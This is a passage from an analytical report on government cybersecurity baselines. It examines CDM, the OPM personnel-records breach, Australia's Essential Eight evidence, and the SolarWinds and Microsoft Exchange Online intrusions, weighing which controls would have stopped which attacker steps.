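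The department did not keep its lead in monitoring. In 2023 GAO found that it had not fully implemented its programme for identifying and monitoring risk. It had authorised only 44% of its nearly 500 systems and had no department-wide continuous monitoring, according to OODA Loop's *Cybersecurity Gaps Plague US State Department, GAO Report Warns*. Its staff still detected a theft of email from Microsoft's cloud that year. In 2026 GAO was still recommending that the department fully implement continuous monitoring, this time for a cloud system.

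### Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation

The idea spread across the government. Streufert moved to the Department of Homeland Security in 2012, according to FedTech's *State Department Keeps an Eye Out for Cyberthreats* (2012). That year Homeland Security set up Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), a programme that gives civilian agencies monitoring tools. The tools identify the hardware and software on an agency's network and look for weaknesses. According to MeriTalk, the results go to the agency's dashboard, which feeds a federal dashboard where CISA and OMB can see results from across the government.

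GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020) found that three agencies had generally deployed the tools but still had shortcomings to address. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) found that the programme had met two of its four goals, reducing exposure to known flaws and bad settings and improving the response to incidents. Exposure fell at 22 of 23 agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Issues Report on CISA's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation Program*. The other two goals were a better view of security across the government and simpler FISMA reporting. GAO also wanted better data and updated guidance on cloud systems, so some of the problems it had found in iPost in 2011 remained.

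In June 2026 CISA changed the rules on which flaws agencies must fix first. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) reports that deadlines now depend on risk. Agencies must give priority to flaws that attackers are already using, that are easy to exploit and automate, and that give broad access to a system. The shortest deadline is three days, and CISA cited AI-automated attacks as the main reason for the change, according to *In the age of AI, CISA changes federal patching rules* (Risky Business). The new rules partly address GAO's old objection because they consider both a flaw's general severity and what attackers are doing.

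CISA is also reconsidering how it buys the tools. In August 2026 it was considering using a single contract to buy about $600 million of security software a year, and replacing CDM's list of approved products (SC Media, *CISA explores single contract for cybersecurity software purchases*, 2026). In October it announced a yearlong review of its services as it rebuilt after staffing cuts (DiMolfetta, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, 2026).

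## The theft of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management

Between July 2014 and the spring of 2015, hackers copied millions of files from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). OPM keeps the US government's personnel records, and at the time it also ran background checks on most people who needed a security clearance. OPM's inspector general had been reporting serious security weaknesses since fiscal 2007, so the controls that auditors said were missing can be compared with the steps the hackers took.

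In *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), the fullest account of those steps, the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff concluded that OPM could have prevented the theft. According to the summary by Krebs on Security (2016), the hackers took 4.2 million personnel records, background reports on more than 21.5 million people, and the fingerprints of 5.6 million of those people. Many observers attribute the theft to hackers working with the Chinese government.

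The background reports covered applicants' gambling debts, drug use and mental health treatment, which would help an intelligence service find people to blackmail or recruit. The files could also expose undercover CIA officers by their absence, because the CIA vetted its own staff. A supposed State Department employee in Beijing with no OPM file was probably a spy. The CIA withdrew officers from the US embassy in Beijing after the theft.

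### Two intruders and one expulsion

On 20 March 2014 the Department of Homeland Security's computer emergency team warned OPM that data was leaving its network. House staff call the intruder behind this first theft Hacker X1. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that attackers had been inside since July 2012. OPM did not start logging traffic in and out of its clearance database until March 2014. A committee staffer told Nextgov that the government would probably never know what the attackers had touched during about 17 months of the intrusion. X1 did take manuals that showed how OPM's systems were laid out and who ran them.

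OPM and Homeland Security watched X1 for two months to learn its methods instead of expelling it immediately. This is a reasonable tactic, since defenders who act too early may leave some of an intruder's footholds in place. On 7 May, during this monitoring, a second hacker, X2, logged in with the OPM credentials of an employee at KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background checks. X2 then installed malicious software and a backdoor, a hidden way to return.

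X1 then installed keyloggers on the workstations of several database administrators. OPM feared that X1 was about to reach the background files, so on 27 May it removed every foothold it had traced to X1, in an operation it called the "Big Bang". OPM did not know that X2 had also been inside for 20 days, and the operation left X2's separate backdoor in place.

X2 copied the background files in July and August and the personnel records in December, and began copying fingerprints on 26 March 2015. According to Dark Reading's *OPM breach two waves of attacks likely connected congressional probe concludes*, the House staff thought the two intrusions were probably connected and possibly coordinated, while OPM had said the attackers were unrelated. SecurityWeek reported that X2 may have used the manuals that X1 stole. If the two were working together, the Big Bang closed one of the attackers' two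 ways in.

### How OPM found the second intruder

OPM discovered X2 in mid-April 2015, about 11 months after the KeyPoint login. Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, set out the evidence in a May 2016 letter. Staff in OPM's security centre noticed an unfamiliar encryption certificate, which software on the network was using to communicate with a malicious internet address. Brendan Saulsbury, a contract engineer, found two servers sending signals to the attackers' control server. The software sending them had the name of a McAfee antivirus file, but OPM did not use McAfee.

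OPM had recently installed the equipment that revealed the certificate. It found the malicious file with a product from the security company Cylance that examined how programs were built, without relying on a list of known threats. Another company, CyTech, also found the malicious software while demonstrating a product at OPM, and some reports credited CyTech with the discovery. Cummings's letter shows that OPM's staff had found the software five or six days earlier.

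### What the auditors had reported

OPM's auditors first declared a material weakness, their most serious category, in fiscal 2007, because the agency lacked security policies and procedures. Esser, the inspector general's head of audits, told Congress that the staff responsible for a system's security often had no security background and did the work on top of another full-time job (Esser, 2015, *OPM*). Many controls therefore remained missing or untested, and OPM failed some of the same FISMA measures year after year.

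The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014) found that 11 of the agency's 47 major systems were running without a valid authorisation, the signed acceptance of risk that federal rules require. Two of the 11 were support systems that hosted more than 65% of the systems OPM operated itself. Two others belonged to the office that ran background investigations, and the inspector general's office co-owned another.

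The auditors blamed the delays partly on the lack of any penalty for missing a deadline. They advised the director to consider shutting down systems that lacked a valid authorisation. OPM's information office replied that it would keep authorisations current and avoid interruptions to the agency's work. OPM did not shut down any of the systems.

OMB, the White House budget office, had required agencies to use smart cards as a second proof of identity on all their systems by the start of fiscal 2012. The audit also found that, at the end of fiscal 2014, more than 95% of OPM's workstations required a card to reach the network, but none of its 47 major applications required one. An intruder who had reached the network could therefore open an application with a stolen username and password.

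The auditors did this work at OPM's headquarters from April to September 2014, while X2 was copying the background files. They published their findings in November. That year they also downgraded the material weakness in security management to a less serious category, because OPM had approved a reorganisation.

### Which controls would have stopped which steps

The House staff linked X2's access to one missing control, a second proof of identity for remote logins. The other matches in the table are inferences from the hackers' movements, the audits and the House Oversight Committee's list of measures that OPM later reported taking.

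| Step | Control that might have helped | Probable effect | Position at OPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 steals manuals | Traffic logs | Earlier discovery, if someone read them | No logs for the clearance database before March 2014 |
| X2 logs in as a KeyPoint employee | Second proof of identity for remote logins | A stolen password alone would fail | House staff date it to early 2015, though auditors described it as already in use in 2014 |
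| X2 installs a backdoor | Software that blocks malicious programs | Could stop it, if the software recognised the threat | OPM reported deploying it by June 2016 |
| X2 survives the Big Bang | Full inventory and monitoring of every system | Better chance of noticing a second intruder | No accurate inventory; central monitoring covered about 80% of major systems |
| X2 copies files out | System that stops sensitive data from leaving | Could block or slow the theft | OPM reported adding one by June 2016 |

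Encryption would probably have helped less than one might expect. At a House Oversight Committee hearing in June 2015, the chairman, Jason Chaffetz, asked why the data was not encrypted. OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, replied that parts of the network were too old for it and that an intruder with valid credentials can often decrypt the files anyway (House Oversight Committee, *OPM*, 2016). The first answer describes a failure to modernise, but the second describes a real limit of encryption, and X2 had entered with valid credentials.

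### The case for the baseline

Defenders of required controls can cite the rule on two-factor login. OMB had set a deadline for it, OPM missed the deadline, and the auditors repeated their recommendation every year from 2012. A thief then used a stolen login, which is the kind of attack two-factor login is meant to stop. The House staff concluded that it would have "precluded continued access by the intruder".

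However, the match is less exact than it looks. The 2014 audit said OPM's remote connection already required a card and a password, but the House staff say OPM adopted two-factor authentication for remote logins in early 2015. Both could be right if KeyPoint's staff connected by another route, or if OPM had left some accounts out. If KeyPoint's accounts already needed a card in May 2014, the rule failed to stop X2.

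The card requirement also had to be in place before X2 arrived, because X2 no longer needed the KeyPoint login once it had a backdoor. OPM had probably introduced the requirement by the time X2 began stealing fingerprints on 26 March 2015. Even in May 2014, it might only have delayed a state attacker, who could have taken over a computer while its user's card was in the reader. But it would have closed an easy route and given the defenders more time, perhaps enough to notice X2 before the Big Bang.

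OPM also had very little money to protect these files. It spent $7 million on cybersecurity in each of fiscal 2013, 2014 and 2015, according to the House Oversight Committee's report. In 2015 that was the lowest total of the 24 agencies listed, and about 33 cents for each person whose background file the hackers stole. The House staff blamed OPM's culture and leadership rather than its technology. A bigger budget might not have changed OPM's priorities, but $7 million a year made it hard to replace old systems and monitor them closely at the same time.

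### The case against the paperwork

Critics of compliance have a better argument about authorisations. In fiscal 2010, auditors criticised OPM's authorisation documents as incomplete and poor, but by fiscal 2012 the documents had improved enough that the auditors no longer listed them as a concern. Attackers entered the network in July 2012, before that fiscal year ended, and the improved documents did not keep them out or reveal their presence.

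Following the auditors' advice to consider shutdowns would not have saved the background files either, because X2 had taken them by August 2014 and the auditors gave the advice in November. Archuleta said at the hearing that the recommendation came after the attackers were already inside. A shutdown might still have prevented the later thefts. But the stolen personnel records were in a data centre run by the Department of the Interior, so closing OPM's own systems would not necessarily have protected them.

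Authorisation involves testing a system's controls as well as writing about them. In fiscal 2014 OPM had adequately tested the controls on only 37 of its 47 systems, and it had not done so for all of them in any year for more than eight years. Thorough tests might have found servers that nobody was monitoring, but OPM would probably have been slow to act on the findings, because it was already failing to fix a long list of weaknesses. On 38 of the 47 systems, some planned repairs were more than 120 days overdue.

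The baseline was partly about detection. The auditors told OPM to compile an inventory, scan every server and connect all its systems to the central monitoring tool. They also warned that the tool produced so many false alarms that analysts had a backlog. Following this advice could have exposed X2 sooner, but a tool connected to every system can still miss an attack it does not recognise. The government's own network monitor, Einstein, compared traffic with a list of known threats, and Andy Ozment of Homeland Security told the hearing that it would never block every threat.

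In *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016), the House Oversight Committee's Democrats credited OPM's new tools with catching the hackers and noted that no one else, including the intelligence agencies, had detected the intrusion. They also found that the government's security requirements for contractors were inadequate. If they are right, this part of the failure lay in the rules themselves, because OPM could have met every requirement for its own systems and still have accepted logins from a contractor with weaker protection.

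A red team could have tested that route by starting with a contractor's password and trying to copy background files. If it had succeeded, the director would have seen how the missing controls combined to leave the files exposed, which an audit with 29 separate recommendations did not show. OPM still might not have made repairs any faster, since it had already put off fixing known weaknesses.

### The 30-day sprint

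In June 2015 OMB launched a 30-day "Cybersecurity Sprint" across the government. Tony Scott, the federal chief information officer, told the hearing that agencies had been ordered to fix critical flaws, search for signs of known attackers, tighten the rules for administrators and other users with special access, and "dramatically accelerate" the adoption of two-factor login. The Department of the Interior told the same hearing that it was enabling two-factor login for all its users.

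Most of this was not new, and the deadline for card login had passed more than three years earlier, but pressure from the White House, Congress and the public had grown. In June 2016 OPM reported that it had finished introducing two-factor login for all users and continuous monitoring of all its systems. That was quick after years of delay, but OPM's claim was about users, so it is not directly comparable with the auditors' finding that no major application required a card. Large civilian agencies reported the 85% coverage for fiscal 2022, seven years after the sprint, so it cannot be used to measure how much they achieved in 30 days.

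Pressure also led OPM to extend authorisations, which did not make any system safer. In April 2015, the month OPM found X2, its chief information officer issued a memo extending every authorisation that had expired or would expire by September 2016, according to an audit that beSpacific quotes. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* found up to 23 major systems without a valid authorisation, about twice as many as the year before. OPM had planned to replace its old infrastructure but soon abandoned the project and left those systems where they were, according to FedScoop's *Audit*.

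In fiscal 2016 OPM began an "authorisation sprint" to clear the backlog. The inspector general acknowledged that the sprint had improved matters and that a system without a valid authorisation is not necessarily insecure. But the assessors had lacked enough accurate information to judge the risks, according to GovConWire's *2 years after massive data breach OPM still has IT vulnerabilities* (2017). The auditors thought the tests of the networks connecting OPM's computers had probably missed flaws that a thorough test would have found.

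## Australia's Essential Eight and the evidence for minimum controls

One of the OPM hackers logged in with a contractor's stolen password. If intelligence services often break in by such ordinary methods, a short list of basic controls could stop many of their operations. This is the best argument for control baselines, and much of the evidence for it comes from Australia's signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). ASD chose its controls by studying real intrusions, so its baseline was threat-informed from the start.

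### How ASD ranked its controls

The ranking began when the agency was still called the Defence Signals Directorate (DSD). DSD's *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2010) set out 35 ways to defend a network against people seeking sensitive data. The agency judged that the first four could have prevented at least 70% of the targeted intrusions it responded to in 2009.

The four controls were to allow only approved programs to run, update applications, update operating systems, and restrict administrator privileges. Suppose an employee opens an emailed document that exploits an old flaw in a PDF reader. Updating the reader would have removed the flaw. If it wasn't updated, the document may try to start a malicious program, but the computer should block any program that hasn't been approved. If the program runs anyway, it has only the privileges of an ordinary employee's account,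 which makes it harder for the attacker to reach other machines.

ASD later made the stronger claim that at least 85% of the intrusions it responded to in 2011 "involved adversaries using unsophisticated techniques" that the four controls together would have mitigated. Much of the activity it observed was aimed at Australia's business dealings, scientific data and government intentions, so the figure is more relevant to espionage than most security statistics are.

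ASD's figure covers only the intrusions that ASD responded to, and skilled attackers are more likely to go unnoticed. Suppose ASD responded to 100 intrusions and the controls would have mitigated 85 of them. If there were another 100 intrusions that nobody noticed, and the controls would have mitigated none of them, the share mitigated would be 85 in 200, or 42.5%. Nobody knows the real number of unnoticed intrusions.

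The 85% is also a judgement about what would have happened if the attackers had used the same techniques against a better-defended network. Some of them would presumably have tried something else. In ASD's *'Top 4' strategies to mitigate targeted cyber intrusions*, the agency applied the figure to intrusion techniques instead of intrusions, which is a different claim. If an attacker has three techniques to try, and the controls have an independent 85% chance of blocking each one, the chance of blocking all three is

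0.85³ ≈ 0.61.

The attacker would get in about 39% of the time. The four controls could still be the best place to start, as ASD argued when explaining why the government had made them mandatory for its agencies.

### The eight controls and their levels

ASD later doubled the list to eight and widened its scope beyond targeted attacks, according to iTnews' *Overhaul of ASD's Top 4 cyber threat strategies*. The table shows the share of Australian government bodies that reached the second of three levels for each control, as reported in ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025).

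| Control | What it involves | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch applications | Install updates for programs promptly | 44% | 45% | 56% |
| Patch operating systems | Do the same for the software that runs each machine | 46% | 51% | 62% |
| Multi-factor authentication | Ask for two or more proofs of identity | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| Restrict administrative privileges | Limit who can change important settings | 40% | 31% | 46% |
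| Application control | Let only approved programs run | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Restrict Microsoft Office macros | Block or check small programs inside documents | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| User application hardening | Remove or limit risky features of programs | 48% | 37% | 49% |
| Regular backups | Keep copies of data and systems for recovery | 70% | 59% | 67% |

The levels in ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) correspond to increasingly capable methods of attack. At Level Zero, an organisation has weaknesses that even basic attacks could exploit. Level One is meant to defend against attackers who use widely available tools and will take any victim they can find. Level Two is meant for those who choose their targets more carefully and put some effort into stealing passwords or getting round weak two-factor login. Level Three is meant for attackers who rely much less on public tools and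 will work around a particular target's defences, for example by stealing the digital token that proves a user has already logged in.

Even Level One is fairly demanding. An organisation must scan its online services for missing updates every day and patch any flaw in them within 48 hours when a working exploit exists. But ASD warns that Level Three, the highest level, will not stop attackers who are willing and able to spend enough time, money and effort on a target. Level Three therefore does not promise protection against a state's top-priority operations.

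### How many government bodies reach Level Two

Since July 2022, Australia has required government departments and similar bodies to reach Level Two on all eight controls. In ASD's 2025 survey, 22% of the 180 respondents did so, up from 15% in 2024 but below the 25% of 2023. Only 101 of the respondents were required to reach Level Two. The government encouraged the rest, which include government-owned companies, to take part in the survey.

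ASD attributes the drop after 2023 mainly to having raised the standard in November of that year in response to attackers' methods. For example, it stopped accepting security questions as a second proof of identity and began to require logins that resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password. The share of bodies at Level Two for this control fell from 54% to 23%, although few of them had probably weakened their logins.

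A body's overall level is that of its weakest control, which partly explains why so few reach Level Two. If results on the eight controls were independent, fewer than 1% of bodies would reach Level Two on all of them, based on the percentages in the table. The actual figure is 22%, so bodies that do well on one control tend to do well on the others.

These figures come from the bodies' own answers, and ASD sent specialists to assess the maturity of only seven high-priority bodies in the same year. The survey also let bodies count alternative safeguards that they thought gave equivalent protection. The true share at Level Two could therefore be lower than 22%. Of the bodies surveyed, 59% said old technology had affected their ability to put the eight controls in place.

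Another government assessment was far more favourable, rating 92% of bodies "Effective" overall under a new compliance-based reporting model and 79% effective in technology security, according to ASD (2026). The two sets of figures do not contradict each other, because this assessment covers all kinds of protective security and uses a different method. But the 92% rating is no reassurance that these bodies can keep attackers out of their computers.

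ASD is replacing the Essential Eight with the Essentials, a series launched in October 2026 with separate chapters for office computing, industrial equipment and cloud services. ASD describes the series as a "threat-informed framework". Organisations will report their security area by area instead of moving up through maturity levels, according to iTnews' *ASD's Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*. This should give a fuller picture, but it may lose the weakest-control rule, which was closer to how an attacker would judge a network. ASD is keeping both frameworks available during the transition, and organisations must meet their existing obligations until regulators change them.

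### Why states use ordinary methods

States have good reasons to use known flaws and stolen passwords when these will work. A stolen password costs little, while a zero-day may lose its value once someone notices it, because the software's maker can then fix the flaw for every other target. Ordinary methods are also easier to deny, because thousands of criminals use the same public tools and finding one on a server does not point to any particular government. In its maturity model, ASD notes that attackers capable of advanced methods may use them on one target and basic methods on another, so it advises organisations to plan for the method of attack rather than the attacker's identity.

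Rob Joyce has publicly supported part of this argument. In January 2016 he ran Tailored Access Operations, the US National Security Agency unit that breaks into foreign networks. In *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, Joyce (2016) said he would discuss the practices that "most effectively frustrate people seeking to exploit networks". He told the audience that he was speaking "as a nation-state exploiter", according to eWeek's *NSA Gives Advice on Defending Against Nation State Attackers*. Joyce evidently thought that defenders could make his unit's work harder, but he had good reason to keep quiet about any method that worked regardless of what defenders did.

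The Salt Typhoon hacking campaign is better evidence. In August 2025, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from other countries published a joint warning about Chinese state-sponsored hackers whose activity overlapped with what security companies had reported under that name (CISA, 2025). The hackers had broken into telecommunications, transport, hotel and military networks and often altered routers to keep long-term access. The stolen data could help Chinese intelligence services track people's movements and communications around the world.

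According to NCSC NZ's *China state-sponsored actors target networks globally*, the Chinese state-sponsored hackers were having "considerable success" with publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Investigators had not seen them use a zero-day. CISA and its partners advised network owners to fix flaws that attackers were already using, centralise their logs and secure equipment at the network edge. The Essential Eight already covers the first of these, and even Level One requires organisations to fix a flaw in an internet-facing router within 48 hours once a working attack on it exists.

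A major state espionage campaign succeeded through weaknesses that basic controls are meant to close. Closing them might not have ended the campaign, because the hackers may have used known flaws only as long as so many networks left them open, and may have had zero-days in reserve. Investigators can also miss a zero-day, especially where a victim kept poor logs. Some state operations bypass the victim's own controls, as when hackers used a stolen signing key to read US officials' email in Microsoft's cloud.

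### What basic controls cost an attacker

Basic controls might also help against attackers who could get past them, by making their intrusions easier to notice. Suppose a security team can investigate 20 alerts a day but receives 200, one of which comes from a spy. If the spy's alert looks like all the others, the team has a 10% chance of reaching it that day. If better controls stop most of the ordinary attacks and reduce the total to 40, the chance rises to 50%. OPM's analysts, who had a backlog of false alarms, could have benefited from having fewer alerts to investigate.

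Controls can also force a state to use its rarer tools more often. Imagine that an intelligence service wants to enter 50 networks and has one good zero-day, and that each use carries a 5% chance that someone will discover the flaw. If 40 of the networks have old, unfixed flaws, the service needs the zero-day only ten times, and the chance of losing it is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If all 50 networks are up to date, the service has to use the zero-day 50 times, and the chance of losing it rises to about 92%. The service would probably drop some targets instead.

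Most of that benefit goes to the less important targets. A state with one zero-day will use it first on the network it most wants to enter, and good basic security elsewhere does little to protect that network. RAND estimates that each leading state can run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. This suggests that an organisation facing a standard operation may persuade the attackers to go elsewhere by fixing its known flaws. An organisation whose data is worth a top-priority operation, as the weights of a leading AI model may be, should expect the attackers to keep trying.

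### Insurance claims and studies of outcomes

Studies of outcomes could show whether organisations with basic controls suffer fewer attacks. A natural subject is Britain's Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme that certifies organisations for having a small set of basic controls. According to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said on the scheme's tenth anniversary that certified organisations were 92% less likely than others to claim on their insurance. She concluded that the government could "now prove" the scheme worked.

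A comparison of this kind cannot prove that, because the two groups probably differed before anyone received a certificate. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held one in February 2024. That is about 0.6%, and organisations that volunteer for a security scheme are likely to be more careful than average. Some may also need the certificate to win a contract, and so may differ from other firms in size or type of business.

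A hypothetical example shows how large this effect would have to be. Suppose certification prevents no claims, and that each year 1% of careful firms and 13% of careless firms make a claim. If every certified firm is careful, but only 5% of the others are, the claim rates will be 1% and 12.4%, making certified firms 92% less likely to claim. A thirteenfold difference between careful and careless firms seems too large to be the whole explanation, so the controls probably do prevent some claims. But the 92% figure could easily overstate their effect several times.

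On the same day, the UK government published an independent evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). According to the government's summary, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, the evaluation found that the scheme was protecting organisations of all sizes, including large ones that also used other standards. The summary describes the scheme's purpose as protection against the most common attacks on the internet. An evaluation of that purpose would not show how well the controls work against a foreign intelligence service.

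*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed studies that measured how well different security measures worked, because no authority was collecting this evidence and using it to rank controls. Attack surface management, which means finding and reducing the systems that outsiders can reach, consistently ranked first. How quickly organisations install updates ranked second.

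The second result supports ASD's emphasis on updates. Attack surface management is not one of the eight controls, but Level One requires organisations to search for unrecorded machines every fortnight and remove online services that vendors no longer support. The two measures may rank highly partly because researchers can observe them by scanning the internet. It would be much harder for them to check whether a company limits its administrators' powers. Woods and Seymour were affiliated with Coalition, which sells cyber insurance and so has an interest in which controls its customers adopt.

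Studies of individual controls also have a selection problem. In the Australian survey, bodies that did well at one control tended to do well at the others. If the same is true of companies, those that install updates quickly probably also have better staff and stronger logins, and a study that does not adjust for this will overstate the benefit of the updates.

Using insurance claims to measure whether controls work is a bigger problem for anyone worried about state attackers. Businesses usually claim when they notice a loss, such as a ransom demand or a week without working computers, so a spy who quietly copies a research file may cause no claim. A control that stopped every criminal but no spies would therefore appear highly effective in the insurance data.

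### What can go wrong under full compliance

Audits and insurance figures are little help in finding flaws in the lists of controls themselves. For *Compliance Cautions* (2020), by Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, six researchers read three US security standards line by line, looking for problems that an organisation could have even if it followed every rule. They then asked experts to evaluate what they had found. Stevens and colleagues described their work as the first empirical evaluation of this kind. They found that fully compliant organisations can still have security problems, and warned that organisations often mistake a high audit score for strong security.

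Some problems with security rules are gaps, like the inadequate security requirements for contractors in the OPM case. Following a rule can also create a problem. The State Department's risk scores penalised passwords older than 60 days, and staff who have to change a password that often may just add a number to the end of the old one. Even the rule to install updates quickly can help an attacker who has tampered with the update, as Russian hackers did after breaking into the software company SolarWinds.

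The study addresses a different question from ASD's. It shows that a standard can leave gaps, but reading the text cannot show how often attackers use those gaps or how many attacks the standard prevents. A list could omit dozens of things and still stop most intrusions. Even if ASD's 85% figure is exactly right, a patient attacker could still find what the list left out. The average result matters a good deal to an organisation that many attackers want to enter, but a single omission may matter more if the organisation has one secret that a powerful state badly wants.

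Many organisations already seem to treat their required controls as incomplete. In *Above and Beyond*, Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) studied organisations that provide essential services, such as electricity and healthcare, and that add their own security measures to fill real or perceived gaps in the rules. ASD calls the Essential Eight a minimum set of preventative measures and similarly advises organisations to add others where their circumstances warrant it. It leaves them to work out which ones they need against a determined state.

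## The SolarWinds and Exchange Online intrusions

An organisation can follow every rule for its own computers and still be exposed if a state breaks into one of its suppliers. In 2020, Russian intelligence entered US agencies' networks through a SolarWinds network management program that the agencies had installed. In 2023, Chinese hackers read US officials' email using a key stolen from Microsoft. Federal security rules covered the victims in both cases but did little to keep the attackers out.

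### A signed update from SolarWinds

The Texas company SolarWinds made Orion, a program that many agencies used to monitor and manage their networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service breached the company as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). The hackers got into the process that produced Orion's updates and hid a backdoor in one component.

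SolarWinds then signed the updates and sent them to its customers. A digital signature shows that a file came from its maker and hasn't been changed since it was signed. The hackers had altered the updates before SolarWinds signed them, so a customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

*SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) explained that the backdoor lay dormant at first and then contacted outside servers using an ordinary web protocol. A customer who tested the update on a spare machine for a day might well have seen nothing unusual. Every customer who installed the update received the backdoor, but the hackers could see which networks made contact and go further only in those that had something they wanted. They gained access to the networks of nine federal agencies, according to *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit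 of Federal Agency Response* (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2022).

The backdoor was new, so it probably matched nothing on the list of known threats that Einstein, the government's network monitor, relied on.

FireEye, a private security firm that was also a victim, found the operation. In late November 2020, it received an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes. FireEye told Congress that this often happens when a popular new phone comes out, but its staff investigated. The hackers had already been in the network for "several months", according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*. CyberScoop reported that they had searched for specific keywords and used the correct username and password for each account. Much of their activity would therefore have looked like an employee's work.

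More than 100 FireEye employees worked on the investigation and went through 50,000 lines of source code before confirming a backdoor in Orion, according to Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020). Few agencies could have assigned that many specialists to investigate one odd phone registration. FireEye disclosed the discovery on 13 December in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020).

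### Which controls bore on Orion

Some common controls were useless or even harmful against the Orion backdoor. An agency that installed updates promptly would have received the backdoor, while one that had not updated Orion for two years might have escaped it. Prompt updating is still worthwhile, because attackers use old flaws far more often than tampered updates. Allowing only approved programs to run would not have helped, because Orion was an approved program.

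Limits on outgoing traffic had a better chance of stopping the attackers. Orion needed to reach the machines it managed but had little need to contact unfamiliar servers on the internet. An agency that let Orion connect to only a short list of outside addresses would probably have cut the backdoor off from its operators.

The hackers got past FireEye's two-factor login, but they had to register a phone to do it, which led to their discovery. Logs can also help expose intruders, but GAO found that agencies had preserved their data to varying degrees, which limited the evidence investigators could collect.

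The government's cloud approval programme had no reason to examine Orion, because agencies ran it on their own networks. When an agency authorised one of those networks, an assessor could check that Orion was up to date, but would have had to audit SolarWinds to check how the software was built.

### A stolen key at Microsoft

When someone logs in to a Microsoft account, the company's identity system issues a token, a digital pass that other services accept in place of a password. The system signs each token with a secret key. Anyone who steals the key can make tokens for other people's accounts without knowing a password or passing a second identity check.

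A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which US officials link to China, obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The key should not have given access to the email of agencies or businesses, but Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, had a flaw that made it accept tokens signed with the key. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group could therefore get into essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

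The group behind the Exchange Online intrusion chose relatively few targets, which Microsoft thought was meant to reduce the risk of discovery. In May and June 2023 it read mail at 22 organisations and in more than 500 personal accounts. Its victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

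The State Department noticed the intrusion first. It had bought a more expensive Microsoft licence that included a detailed log of mailbox access. Its security staff had used the log to write their own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to detect unusual patterns in how applications opened mailboxes. On 16 June the alert went off several times. The activity could have been normal, and the alert had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

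The department's compliance was poor, since it had authorised fewer than half of its systems. Detecting one intrusion does not prove that its security was strong overall. But a full set of authorisations would not have revealed a forged token. The alert did so because the people who wrote it had spent three years dealing with suspicious access to mailboxes.

The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft a week later. The department did not have the expensive licence, so Microsoft could switch on the detailed log but could not supply records of earlier activity. The board wanted cloud companies to provide such logs free and keep them for at least six months. It also heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail, so free access would probably not have been enough for most of the other victims.

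### What the review board concluded

The board, a group of government officials and private experts, found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft replaced its consumer signing keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process caused a major outage. It had no automated process ready to take over, and no alert for keys that were too old. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but the key still worked more than two years later. If Microsoft had replaced its keys every month, a stolen key would have been useful for a month at most, unless the attackers could steal the next one too.

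The board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", partly because other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, kept a database of many of the tokens it issued, so that it could reject any it had not issued. Google had rebuilt its identity system after a Chinese hacking campaign in 2009 that investigators connect to Storm-0558. The board learned about these controls mainly from the companies themselves, and nobody had tested them against the same attackers, but they do show that better protection was feasible.

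The board also criticised Microsoft's public statements. In September 2023 Microsoft said the hackers had probably taken the key from a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realised that it had found no such file containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. Until then, a customer who believed the statement would have thought Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of the theft, but when the board finished its review, the company still did not know how or when the theft had happened.

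In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the agency behind the SolarWinds intrusion, had broken into its corporate email. Rob Joyce, the former NSA hacking chief and a member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, wrote that he had since seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its basic security (*Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024).

### What FedRAMP had examined

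The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews cloud services so that each agency does not have to repeat the work. OMB set it up in 2011, and it takes many of its requirements from SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls agencies use for their own systems.

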